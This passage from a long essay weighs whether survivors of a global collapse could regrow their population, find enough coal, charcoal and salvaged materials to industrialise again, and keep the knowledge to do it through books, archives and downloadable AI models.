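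They also consider a war that kills half the population and destroys half of all machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages do not change, and neither does fertility in standard economic models. The population permanently stays at half of what it would have been without the war.

To compare disasters, they divide the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1, as does the war that halves everything, while a disaster followed by full recovery scores close to 0. If governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar saves the same number of present lives whichever risk it goes toward, a donor who cares about all generations should rank risks by this score. Preventing the war would then be as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

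If Parfit's first war, which kills 99% of people, left humanity at 1% of its former path for good, it would destroy 99% of the future's value, and killing the survivors would destroy only the remaining 1%. Most people would then be right to rank the first loss as the greater one.

The weakest part of Alexandrie and Eden's argument is its treatment of land. They assume that machines and buildings can substitute for natural resources, which is reasonable for a modern economy but not for people ploughing with oxen. A war that killed half the world's people and destroyed half its factories would leave most of its fields, so each surviving farmer would have about twice as much land. Alexandrie and Eden reject the Malthusian model for modern societies, where fertility has fallen as incomes rose, but a deep collapse would leave a farming society. Europe's regrowth after the Black Death, a loss far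 above 13%, fits the Malthusian model. But medieval Europeans had neither modern contraception nor a habit of small families, so survivors of a modern collapse might not follow the same pattern.

Pinsent thinks this habit would persist. He also compares three models, based on natural limits, fertility and the demographic transition (the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones). He rejects the natural limits model because Canada has plenty of land but few births, while Nigeria is poor but has many. In his fertility model, the loss of pensions and contraceptives raises birth rates, but a woman who planned to have one or two children doesn't suddenly want five. If women averaged four surviving children, a billion people could become eight billion in three generations, but he thinks this is very unlikely.

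The demographic transition model gives him two routes. Survivors who rebuild quickly bring death rates down, and birth rates follow within much less than 200 years, so the population peaks well below today's level. Survivors who fail to rebuild quickly might need 2,000 years of slow growth to go from one billion to eight, and he fears that they might never industrialise again. (Rodriguez separately guesses that regaining industry would take a couple of thousand years at the longest.)

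### Would selection or poverty raise birth rates?

One reply to these arguments is that low fertility won't last, because if some families have many children and those children do the same, their descendants will eventually be the majority. Geruso and Spears answer that large families are getting smaller and that many children leave the groups they grew up in. A group grows through its own births only if the number of children per woman, multiplied by the share of children who stay, exceeds about 2.05. A group averaging six children per woman grows if 35% of them stay, but one averaging 2.5 needs more than 80% to stay. Geruso and Spears expect many high-fertility groups to be below two children per woman soon.

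They also cite a simulation in which a small high-fertility group needed about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is too slow to prevent a decline by 2300, but it might be soon enough to prevent extinction. At American fertility the population roughly halves each century, so eight billion people would become about 60 million in seven centuries. Ten million survivors of a collapse would become fewer than 80,000, which is where Rodriguez's danger zone begins. However, a population that had farmed for seven centuries would be safer than the novice farmers she had in mind.

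A population that small could not keep making contraceptive pills, however, and children would again work on the farm and support their parents in old age, so poverty would probably raise birth rates long before selection did. If Rodriguez is right that subsistence farmers have the best chance of surviving a collapse, many survivors would also come from places where large families are still common, and Pinsent's woman who planned on one or two children would be less typical than he assumes. Pinsent himself expects a return to pre-industrial life to raise fertility enough to help protect against extinction.

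Some people might also come to want more children. Karpf's *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* criticises Geruso and Spears's book *After the Spike* for dismissing the possibility that future generations will have different preferences. Geruso and Spears's chapter is more careful, and cites a forecast that gives a 10% chance of fertility returning to replacement level by 2300. Neither the forecast nor the criticism is about people who have lived through a collapse.

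The stronger reason to expect regrowth is that poor populations tend to have more children, but it holds only while people are poor. Once the survivors' descendants had clinics, schools and contraceptives again, their birth rates would probably fall as ours did, and the population might level off or begin to shrink at one or two billion. That would still be more people than the world had when it first industrialised.

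## Is there enough fuel and material left to industrialise again?

Britain's early factories used coal from close to the surface, where seams were in some places exposed on hillsides and beaches. That coal made it possible to build the machines that reached deeper coal. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines and could run on small coal that was hard to sell. People have since dug up most of the shallow coal in the places that industrialised first. Survivors of a collapse might therefore need steam engines to reach the remaining coal, but lack the easily mined coal needed to build them.

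Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch, thinks that survivors of a collapse today would have little easily reached oil but plenty of coal that they could dig from open pits. In a 2015 essay, he asked whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." Dartnell later explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the essay assumed there was no coal within reach, perhaps because the collapse came a century or two from now.

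### How much coal is left

Rodriguez argues against the worry that too little fuel is left to industrialise again. Her example is the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice her figure for all of Britain in 1850. It is a surface mine, so nobody has to sink a shaft. The argument comes from a 2019–2020 draft that she later posted with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

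Her comparison slightly favours the mine. The first British government figure, for 1853, is about 72 million tonnes, so output in 1850 was probably above 60 million. Wyoming's coal also gives about a quarter less heat per tonne than Britain's did. In energy terms, the mine's output was still roughly equal to the whole country's.

North Antelope Rochelle has shrunk since then. *Coal Beneath Federal Lands in the United States* (Shaffer, Johnston and Kinney, 2026) gives its 2024 output as 59.8 million short tons (a short ton is 0.907 tonnes) and its reserves as 1.3 billion, enough for about 22 years at that rate. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the energy in the mine at 24 exajoules (24 billion billion joules), and in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he compares this with the 44 exajoules that the world used between 1800 and 1850. The 44 exajoules must be for coal alone,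 since people were burning something like 20 exajoules of wood and other plant matter every year.

The same notes put the world's surface coal reserves in 2010 at 7,800 exajoules, slightly more than all the fossil fuel burned between 1800 and 1980. The world now gets about 165 exajoules a year from coal, roughly 40% of it (65 exajoules) from surface mines. At that rate, surface mining has used about 1,000 exajoules since 2010, leaving about 6,800.

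One benchmark for the coal needed to industrialise again is the amount people burned in the nineteenth century, about 450 exajoules. At the present rate, surface reserves would fall to that level in about a century, or in about 40 years if surface mines had to supply all the world's coal. These estimates assume that nobody finds more coal and that demand stays the same, though demand could well fall. US output in 2023 was 578 million short tons, less than half its 2008 peak, according to OK Energy Today's *Report shows US production of coal has declined* (2025).

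### Could survivors reach it?

Coal is of little use to people who live far from it. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2024* estimates that the country has 104.6 billion short tons of recoverable surface coal, enough to sustain total US coal production at the 2023 rate for about 180 years. But 38.4 billion tons of it are in Montana and 10.9 billion in Wyoming, a long way from any port. Before canals and railways, carting coal about ten miles by road could double its price. Illinois, with 10 billion tons and good rivers, would be a better place to start. Dartnell also mentions shallow coal in China and Russia.

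Other estimates are much larger. Shaffer and colleagues count 181 billion short tons of federal coal under less than 500 feet of cover in the Powder River Basin, which straddles Wyoming and Montana. The EIA's figure is lower because it includes only coal that geologists have mapped in some detail and excludes what mining would leave behind. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Releases Major Update on Coal Potential Beneath Federal Lands* reports enough coal for at least 600 years of American consumption, but that includes coal under as much as 3,000 feet of rock, which survivors could not reach.

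Even 500 feet is a lot to remove with a shovel. A more typical Wyoming pit might have 60 metres of rock above a 20-metre seam, so workers would have to move about five tonnes of rock for each tonne of coal. The labourers who dug Britain's railway cuttings reportedly moved up to 20 tonnes a day each. At a quarter of that rate, a worker would uncover one tonne of coal a day, about as much as a British miner dug in 1850. Digging out the coal and hauling the rock up from a deep pit would take additional labour. Mining this way would be slow and expensive but possible, and steam shovels, which date from the 1830s, would make it much easier.

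The type of coal is a bigger problem. Blast furnaces need coke, which is coal baked until it is nearly pure carbon, and Powder River coal crumbles instead of forming strong lumps. Of the 34 mines that Shaffer and colleagues list on federal land, only three produce coal for steelmaking, all of them underground mines in Alabama. Mines on private land in Appalachia also produce it. Survivors in Wyoming would have plenty of coal for boilers but none they could use to smelt iron in the usual way.

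### Charcoal

Ironmakers used charcoal before they had coke, and Brazil still makes some of its steel with charcoal. Charcoal is wood baked with too little air to burn, which leaves mostly carbon. It burns hotter than wood and contains very little sulphur, which weakens iron.

Replacing all of Britain's 1850 coal with charcoal would take a forest nearly twice the area of Great Britain. Sixty million tonnes of coal hold about as much energy as 54 million tonnes of charcoal. A simple kiln turns four tonnes of dry wood into one of charcoal, so the kilns would need 216 million tonnes of wood a year. If people cut the trees to the stump every decade or two and let them regrow, a wood yields about five tonnes per hectare a year, so the forest would have to cover about 430,000 square kilometres.

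| Replacement for Britain's 1850 coal | Managed forest needed |
|---|---|
| Charcoal for everything, from traditional woods | 430,000 km² |
| Wood burned directly, without making charcoal | 240,000 km² |
| Charcoal for everything, from modern eucalyptus plantations | 80,000 km² |
| Charcoal for iron only, from traditional woods | 28,000 km² |

The second row uses the rule in *The Truth About Energy* that coal is about twice as efficient a fuel as wood. The third assumes a yield of 20 tonnes per hectare, which good plantations in Brazil reach, and kilns that need only three tonnes of wood per tonne of charcoal. The last row assumes 2.3 million tonnes of iron a year and 1.5 tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron, which would take an area about an eighth the size of Great Britain. A country could spare that much land if it kept its charcoal for the furnaces and heated its homes with something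 else.

Replacing all the coal Britain used in 1850 would have taken about two hectares of traditional woodland for each of its roughly 21 million people. If 500 million survivors used as much energy per head, they would need about a billion hectares, a quarter of the world's present forest. Eight billion people would need more than all the land on Earth. Dartnell expects trees to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, so wood would be plentiful at first. As the population recovered, food and fuel would again compete for land, as they did around English towns under Elizabeth I, when rising wood prices pushed people towards coal.

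Charcoal suits a small industrial society much better than a large one. Survivors could probably use it to build steam engines and dig deeper mines, but a heavily populated world without coal would need another source of heat.

### Water, wind and salvaged solar panels

Electricity is easier to get. Wind and water have driven mills for centuries, and anyone who knows that a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire produces a current can attach a generator to a mill. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator. It produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy in all forms. She also describes people who built floating generators out of car alternators during the Bosnian War.

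Falling water is better still because it delivers a lot of power in one place. Norway, which has almost no coal on its mainland, began making nitrogen fertiliser with hydroelectricity in 1905. MacAskill's notes list Argentina and Brazil among the countries that at first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas. But all these countries could buy steel and machinery from countries that burned coal, which survivors of a global collapse could not do.

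Solar panels would be useful to salvage but very hard to make. Dartnell points out that the silicon in them must be extremely pure, and that purifying it takes much the same technology as making computer chips. A society would already need plenty of energy to make the panels. He suggests mirrors instead, which are simple to make and can concentrate sunlight to boil water and drive a turbine.

The world has installed more than two terawatts of solar panels. If survivors kept 1% of them working, those panels would generate about 21 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the same as 420,000 of Rodriguez's converted windmills. Panels typically lose around half a percent of their output a year, so an intact one might still give three-quarters of its original power after fifty years. Inverters, which supply the alternating current that most appliances use, usually fail much sooner, though panels can run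 a pump or charge a battery without one. Salvaged panels could help the first two or three generations, but if rebuilding took several centuries, most would fail long before anyone could replace them.

### Why heat is harder to supply than electricity

Making steel and cement takes large amounts of heat. A blast furnace has to melt iron at around 1,500°C, and a cement kiln bakes limestone and clay at about 1,450°C. Making iron also takes carbon from the fuel to remove the oxygen in the ore. Coke and charcoal supply both the heat and the carbon, but windmills don't directly supply either.

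Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* explains that heating with electricity is difficult because heat strong enough to melt a material also tends to damage the heater. Fuel is supposed to be destroyed as it burns, but an electric heater has to survive for the next batch.

Power is another obstacle. A modern electric arc furnace uses about 400 kilowatt-hours to make a tonne of steel from scrap, so the windmill's yearly output would be enough for about 125 tonnes. But the furnace draws tens of megawatts while it runs, and the windmill delivers an average of less than six kilowatts. On a larger scale, *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) estimates that a single fossil-fuel power station can match 10 to 100 square kilometres of solar panels. Only a large dam could give survivors that much power without fuel, and building one takes a great deal of cement.

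Rich countries haven't worked out how to clean up steel and cement production either. According to MacAskill's notes, the parts that are hardest to clean up account for about 9% of the world's emissions. Hydrogen is one possible solution, but survivors could not produce much of it without a large surplus of electricity.

Survivors could get by with less, though. Lime mortar needs only about 900°C, which a wood-fired kiln can reach, and the Romans mixed lime with volcanic ash to make concrete. Charcoal can supply the heat and carbon for iron. According to Long Now, Dartnell's best bet for a world without coal is wood for heat and renewable energy for electricity, though he thinks this would work only for a fairly small population. The forest figures support both points.

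### Metals, sulphur and phosphorus

Survivors would have easier access to metal than people did in 1750, because mining has already moved metal from the ground into buildings, cars and wires, where it would remain after a collapse. Dartnell says that even badly corroded metal would be a rich ore a thousand years later, and that blacksmiths could smelt it with the methods of the 1600s. Rust can be up to 70% iron, compared with about 60% for good iron ore. Copper ore mined today is often less than 1% copper, while the copper in old electrical cable is nearly pure.

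The world's buildings, machines and vehicles contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel, or 60 tonnes each for 500 million survivors. At the rate Britain made iron in 1850, about 0.11 tonnes per person a year, that would last more than five centuries, though any steel that rusted away out of reach would shorten this. Aluminium would be even more worth salvaging, because extracting it from ore takes a great deal of electricity, whereas a charcoal fire is easily hot enough to melt scrap, at 660°C.

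Concrete is harder to reuse because a demolished building leaves only rubble. Reinforced concrete also starts to degrade after about twenty years, according to MacAskill's notes. Rare metals are spread thinly through electronics, so recovering them would require chemistry that early survivors would lack.

Sulphur is needed to make sulphuric acid, which is used in making fertilisers, batteries and explosives. Rodriguez says that people have already taken most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits, but that survivors could roast pyrite (fool's gold) instead. British acid makers made the same switch when Sicily's rulers drove up the price of sulphur in 1838. Oil and gas companies have also left millions of tonnes of pure sulphur in blocks on the ground in Alberta, which would give survivors in western Canada a ready supply.

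Phosphorus is the hardest of the main plant nutrients to replace, because much of what farmers spread washes away. Small farms can use crushed bones, which release their phosphorus more readily after treatment with sulphuric acid. Larger farms would need phosphate rock. World reserves would last about 300 years at today's rate of mining, and a smaller population would need much less. But about 70% of the reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so survivors elsewhere would need ships and trading partners, or would have to return their own waste to the fields.

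Rodriguez guesses that depleted natural resources would slow recovery and leftover goods would speed it up, with the goods mattering slightly more. She estimates that survivors would industrialise at between half and one and a half times the original speed, so she doesn't know whether they would be faster or slower than the first time. She would like someone else to give the question more thought.

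### A hotter world

When Rodriguez posted her draft, she added that she had become more pessimistic, mainly because of extreme warming. She thought it might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Her draft had assumed that people who lost the skill of farming would soon regain it, because several regions had taken it up independently once the last ice age ended and the climate became stable. Extreme warming could end that stability.

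According to MacAskill's notes, each trillion tonnes of carbon emitted causes about 1.65°C of warming, and other greenhouse gases add roughly a quarter to the total. Three trillion tonnes would therefore cause about 6.2°C. People have emitted about 0.7 trillion tonnes so far and would reach three trillion in about two more centuries at the present rate. MacAskill's best guess is that the warming would then stay at about the same level for ten thousand years, because melting ice would roughly offset the slow fall in greenhouse gases.

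MacAskill doubts that even 15°C of warming would end farming. The major food crops die at somewhere between 40 and 50°C, and according to his notes, North America, Europe and China would stay below those limits. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes a passage from his book in which he argues that farming would suffer in the tropics, but that temperate regions would do better and frozen land further north would open up. He also expects outdoor work to become harder in the tropics, while richer countries adapt.

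That is a reasonable argument against warming as a direct cause of collapse, but it is weaker when applied to recovery. After a collapse there would be no rich countries to adapt, and people would farm by hand in the heat, without air conditioning or newly bred seed. The subsistence farmers whom Rodriguez considers most likely to survive a collapse live mostly in the tropics and subtropics. Their crops could still grow somewhere, but the farmers might have to move thousands of kilometres to land with unfamiliar soils and seasons, where other survivors might already be living.

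Continued heavy burning of coal would also deplete it and warm the climate at the same time. A collapse in the next few decades would leave billions of tonnes of surface coal and a climate a few degrees warmer than before industrialisation. A collapse after two more centuries of heavy burning could leave no surface coal and a much hotter climate.

### Keeping coal in the ground

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that easily reached fossil fuels may be crucial to industrialising again. He sees this as one more reason to stop using fossil fuels quickly, since whatever stays underground could help people rebuild after a disaster. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models civilizations that collapse and recover, gives the first claim some support. The rate at which a society uses up its resources was among the model's most influential inputs in nearly every scenario.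 That result is partly built in, because running out of resources is the main cause of collapse in most of the scenarios.

MacAskill also proposed buying a coal mine and closing it. John Halstead, who had worked with him, spent about 50 hours researching the idea and talked to more than ten experts. *Should we buy coal mines?* (Halstead, 2022) estimated that a twenty-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost more than $6 billion, including land restoration and the government's lost royalties. American law also requires companies to mine federal coal or give up the lease, so a buyer could not legally leave it in the ground. Even where a purchase was legal, the mine might have closed anyway as demand fell.

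A commenter on Halstead's post worked out roughly what the insurance would be worth:

- The chance of a civilizational collapse over the relevant period is 2%, and the chance that survivors never regain industry is 5%. Together, that is a one in 1,000 risk.
- Only 5% of the world's mineable coal will stay in the ground without intervention. Doubling the fossil fuel left would remove 5% of the risk, or 50 in a million.
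- Saving an extra 1% of all fossil fuel would therefore be worth 10 in a million, and saving 1% of coal about half of that.
- The world's coal reserves are worth about $25 trillion. Owners elsewhere would mine more to fill the gap, so keeping 1% in the ground would take about $500 billion.

A billion dollars would therefore lower the risk of permanent failure by about one in 100 million. The commenter estimated that governments would get about twenty times as much from the same money by spending it on clean energy research. Such research also keeps coal in the ground, because it makes coal less attractive to burn.

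Every input is a guess, but the most doubtful ones probably overstate coal's value. If demand falls enough for half the world's coal to stay in the ground, saving another 1% would add much less to what survivors could use. However, another commenter pointed out that mines too expensive to run would cost far less, perhaps $10–100 million for a billion tonnes. But as Halstead replied, these mines are the least likely to need saving. Their coal is also presumably harder to dig.

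Another suggestion was to buy the coal itself and store it near water. *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* argues for a national reserve, and notes that the FTX Foundation, a charity tied to a cryptocurrency exchange that later failed, had suggested leaving coal underground to help humanity recover. Survivors would not have to mine a stockpile, but coal in the open air slowly loses energy, and Powder River coal is known for catching fire by itself. If the coal had to last for centuries, it would be much better to leave it in a shallow seam close to a river.

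## Would the necessary knowledge survive?

A shallow coal seam beside a river would help only people who knew how to use coal to make steam or iron. Survivors could learn some of this from books. The rest is tacit knowledge, or skill that written instructions do not fully capture and that people pass on through demonstration and practice. A book can give the right temperature for forging iron, but a smith without a thermometer judges it by the colour of the metal, and usually learns the colours from another smith.

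### What a book can teach

Some of the most valuable knowledge takes almost no skill to apply. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that he would most like to tell people 2,000 years ago about germ theory and how to make a microscope. People who know that tiny living things cause disease have a reason to boil their water and wash their hands. Dartnell thinks the Romans could have built microscopes if anyone had told them how, and he once made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells, chalk and soda ash.

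Penicillin is much harder, and the wartime Netherlands is close to an experiment in making it. Germany occupied the country in May 1940, three months before a team at Oxford first published on the drug, and from 1943 the Allies banned publications about it. Burns (2005), in *The Development of Penicillin in the Netherlands 1940-1950*, investigated how a yeast factory in Delft made it anyway. According to Bio Based Press's *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 28. The success of Bacinol*, the factory's researchers began with a single article from 1929, the year Alexander Fleming first described penicillin. They learned that the drug worked from BBC broadcasts and a leaflet dropped by British planes. They began collecting mould samples in January 1944, and within about three months they had chosen a strain and repeated Fleming's results. They grew the mould in milk bottles to avoid suspicion. They didn't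 receive a Swiss article with the full experimental details until that September. In November 1945 their penicillin cured a patient with a life-threatening infection.

The Delft researchers already had most of the skills that the 1929 article left out. The factory had long experience of fermentation, and its adviser, the microbiologist Albert Kluyver, had published a method for growing yeast submerged in liquid in 1933. One of the world's best collections of moulds was a short train ride away. Burns contrasts Delft with unsuccessful efforts in France, Germany and Japan. Bio Based Press's *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 27. Development of penicillin in the Netherlands* (2021) describes a rival group of eight Dutch institutes and companies that produced a substance called Expansine. It killed a wider range of bacteria than penicillin and was easier to purify, but it was too toxic to use inside the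 body.

Survivors could learn from a textbook which moulds to look for, what to feed them, how to draw penicillin out of the broth with acid and a solvent, and why to beware of Expansine. But they would have to practise keeping other microbes out of the broth for days, noticing when a batch had gone wrong, and purifying the penicillin before it broke down. Fleming never managed to purify it. Survivors with a textbook would know far more chemistry than he did, but few of them would have his training in handling bacteria.

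Objects can also preserve knowledge that is hard to write down. Rodriguez gives the example of the lead screw, the long threaded rod that moves a lathe's cutting tool at a steady rate. Engineers needed 200–300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screws, partly because the best way to cut an accurate screw is with a machine that already contains one. Survivors who salvaged a single lead screw could cut many more. Rodriguez also mentions a machinist who built a whole metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Others have since done the same using a seven-book series. She calls this an imperfect proof of concept. These hobbyists didn't have to grow their own food and had probably seen a lathe before.

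Living teachers would be better than books or objects, but rare skills might have none left. If 10,000 people in the world have some skill and 90% of humanity dies, about 1,000 of them should survive. If 99.99% die, the expected number is one, and there is a 37% chance that there are none. Fewer people would have the skill to begin with if AI had already taken over the work and people had stopped practising it.

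### How small groups lose skills

Skills that survive a collapse can still fade afterwards. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models how this happens. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than their teacher, typically by an amount *α*. Their results also vary, by an amount *β*, so a learner occasionally makes a lucky mistake and does better. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

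−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Suppose a typical learner of canoe-building ends up 8 points below the best builder (*α* = 8), and *β* is 1. About one learner in 3,000 then surpasses the teacher. Among 4,000 learners, there is a 74% chance that somebody does, and the best is on average 0.9 points better than the teacher. Among 800 learners, the chance is 24%, and the best is on average 0.7 points worse. The next generation copies this weaker builder, and after ten generations the craft has lost about seven points. Skill holds steady on average with e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577) learners, or about 1,670. For an easier craft, where the typical gap is 5 points, 83 learners are enough. A small population can therefore improve at simple crafts while it loses difficult ones.

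Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia 10,000–12,000 years ago. He estimates that it had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, of whom about 800 would have been learners of any one craft. The Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, while Australians across the strait had hundreds more, including barbed spears, nets and boomerangs. Tasmanians had apparently lost some of these tools. Seven thousand years ago, people at a site called Rocky Cape left one bone tool for every three stone ones. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and soon afterwards bone tools disappeared. Henrich rejects the idea that such tools were useless in a cold maritime climate, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had bows, fishing nets and sewn clothing.

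Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disagree, arguing that bone points are the only tool Tasmanians definitely gave up, and that making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on to weave baskets and build waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along as they swam.

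Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two found that larger populations had more complex toolkits, and six found no link. In four of those six, only the riskiness of the environment mattered. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* discusses a related objection from the anthropologist Dwight Read, that some small populations maintain very complex technologies. Vaesen and colleagues add that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the population effect vanishes in simulations where everyone learns this way.

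Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that children typically start with a parent and later copy someone better. The original model allows for this. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time, skills change more slowly, but the break-even number stays the same. Henrich and colleagues also argue that a census is the wrong measure, because members of a small band who often meet their neighbours have many people to learn from. But they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

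Laboratory experiments have given mixed results on whether larger groups accumulate more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which they did. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which participants made paper planes after studying the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes improved over the generations only when participants studied one person's work, perhaps because the others had too much to remember.

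The evidence for farmers is more favourable to Henrich. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues compared 40 farming and herding groups in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) and found more varied and complex toolkits in the larger groups. Vaesen and colleagues object to such findings because larger societies also have more specialists, who may be more skilled simply because they practise more. Either way, small groups of survivors would probably struggle to keep complex skills, since a village of 200 can't support a full-time toolmaker, a glassblower and a doctor.

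Rodriguez's worst case could leave 800 groups of 1,000 people. With Henrich's ratio of one learner to five people, an isolated group would have 200 learners for each craft, enough to keep skills for which *α*/*β* is below 5.9. If all the groups exchanged apprentices freely, there would be 160,000 learners, and the limit would rise to 12.6. If the model is even roughly right, scattered groups are more likely to lose difficult skills, although, as Rodriguez argues, they are also harder to wipe out.

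Books would weaken this effect. Henrich's model assumes that people learn only from the generation just before them, while a reader can learn from someone who died centuries ago.

### Skills that people stopped using

Rodriguez mentions two losses that books and surviving examples might not have prevented. In one, the people of the Torres Islands, in the north of Vanuatu, stopped building seaworthy canoes and were unable to leave for generations. She takes the case from the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who described it in 1912. Rivers thought that a craft could vanish when its few specialists died. On a small island, a single epidemic could kill them all, and the craft would be lost much faster than in Henrich's model of gradual decay.

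Her other example is Roman concrete. She writes that people mostly lost the ability to build with it until 1824, when Portland cement was patented, although the Pantheon was standing in Rome the whole time. That date is a little late, because the engineer John Smeaton was making mortar that hardened under water in the 1750s. The written recipe also survived. The Roman architect Vitruvius recommended two parts of volcanic ash to one of lime for harbour works, medieval scribes copied his book, and printers published it in the 1480s.

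Vitruvius's instructions for making mortar may have been incomplete. He describes mixing lime with water before adding it, but recent chemical analyses suggest that Roman builders often added it dry and let it heat the mixture. Lack of demand was probably the larger problem, because few medieval rulers were building harbours or giant domes. Volcanic ash was also expensive to ship to northern Europe. A written recipe doesn't keep a craft alive when nobody is paying for the product, but it does make the craft easier to revive when demand returns.

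### What would be left to read

The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez estimates that 700,000 of them are in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. She expects these to be enough for some groups to relearn basic medicine, farming, physics and chemistry, and guesses that surviving knowledge would speed up recovery by a factor of 1.1 to 2.

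The figure of 80,000 is too high for libraries in dry places, because countries with deserts tend to have most of their people, and so their libraries, in the wetter parts. Most of the world's libraries also belong to schools. If one in a hundred of the 80,000 has useful technical books, and one in ten of those collections lasts two centuries, 80 collections would remain. That could be plenty if people nearby could read them and knew what they were.

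How long they would last depends on the material:

- Much of the paper made between about 1850 and the 1980s contains acid and can turn brittle within a century. Acid-free paper should last several hundred years in a cool, dry room, but not under a leaking roof.
- Modern microfilm can last about 500 years in controlled storage. Older acetate film can decay within fifty.
- Hard drives, memory cards and most discs last from a few years to a few decades, and nobody can read them without a working computer.

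Language would change too. English speakers can still follow Thomas Malory's fifteenth-century stories of King Arthur but need a translation for *Beowulf*, which is at least a thousand years old. Survivors' descendants would probably have similar trouble with today's manuals after five hundred or a thousand years, unless people kept reading and copying them.

Dartnell mainly worries that libraries don't explain things in a useful order. Their books describe how industry works now, and a village with a charcoal furnace can't go straight to a modern steelworks. While researching his guide, he downloaded about 10 gigabytes of documents on simple technology for poor regions. He found 80% of them useless and about 5% "absolute gold dust", and he had years of scientific training to help him tell the difference. His own book is only 300 pages long and covers mathematics in a footnote.

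### Archives for the distant future

Soon after the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's head librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about preserving a record of civilization. Conant had helped run the atomic bomb project and had briefly feared, during the first test, that the bomb had set the atmosphere on fire. He suggested microfilming important books and burying about ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They abandoned the plan because news of it might cause panic and because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway. According to Rodriguez's draft, Metcalf later worked to build up collections at universities in the southern hemisphere. That was probably a better idea, since librarians look after books that people use.

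Several archives exist. Long Now (2014) describes its Manual for Civilization, a collection in San Francisco of books for rebuilding society, including Dartnell's. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, holds more than a million samples of crop seeds as a backup for seed banks elsewhere. The Arctic World Archive, in an old coal mine nearby, stores data on photographic film that its makers expect to last for centuries. Microsoft has developed a way of writing data into glass with lasers, and several laboratories have encoded files in DNA.

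The table asks how useful each would be to people without computers.

| Archive | Could they find it? | Could they read it? | Could they use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's microfilm (never made) | Unlikely, if it was buried without markers | Yes, with strong lenses and sunlight | Only after a very long search |
| Manual for Civilization | If they lived near San Francisco and the building survived | Yes, if they knew English | Partly, with practice |
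| Svalbard seeds | Only with a seagoing ship and some idea of where to look | They would need only the labels | Yes, if the seeds were still alive |
| Arctic World Archive | Only with a ship, and the archive is deep in a mine | Some pages with a magnifier, but most of the data needs a computer | Very little of it |
| Glass plates | They might take them for ordinary glass | No, this needs a special microscope and software | No |
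| DNA | They would see only a tube of powder or liquid | No, this needs a sequencing machine | No |

Seeds are the most usable because nobody has to decode them. They would also be valuable because many farmers now buy hybrid seed each year and get poorer, uneven crops if they replant their own harvest. A sample in the Svalbard vault usually holds about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed yields 40, a sample would grow to 32 million seeds after three harvests, enough to sow about eight hectares. Without electricity, though, the vault's cooling would stop, and the surrounding permafrost is much warmer than the −18°C at which the seeds are kept. Survivors would do better to try one of the roughly 1,700 other seed banks, many of which are near farmland.

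Written archives could copy a feature of Long Now's Rosetta Disk, a nickel disc with thousands of pages of text in more than a thousand languages. The words around its edge start large enough to read with the naked eye and shrink as they spiral inwards, so a finder would realise that a microscope would reveal more. Dartnell suggests putting large, obvious markers above stores of knowledge. Many cheap copies in inhabited places would probably be better than either, because people would already know what they were when the collapse came.

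### Could AI models teach survivors?

Some companies let anyone download their AI models, which can then run without an internet connection. An ordinary laptop can run a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which takes up about 5 gigabytes. The largest downloadable models have around a trillion parameters and need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so they run only on servers or very expensive desktops. Power would not be the main problem. A laptop drawing 50 watts uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours in four hours, which one salvaged solar panel could supply on most days.

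A model could fill the gap that Dartnell sees in libraries. A villager could describe the available tools and materials in their own language and ask for the next step. Models that accept pictures could also suggest why a pot had cracked or a crop had turned yellow. That would replace part of what an apprentice gets from a teacher, although a model can't guide someone's hands or smell that a broth has gone bad.

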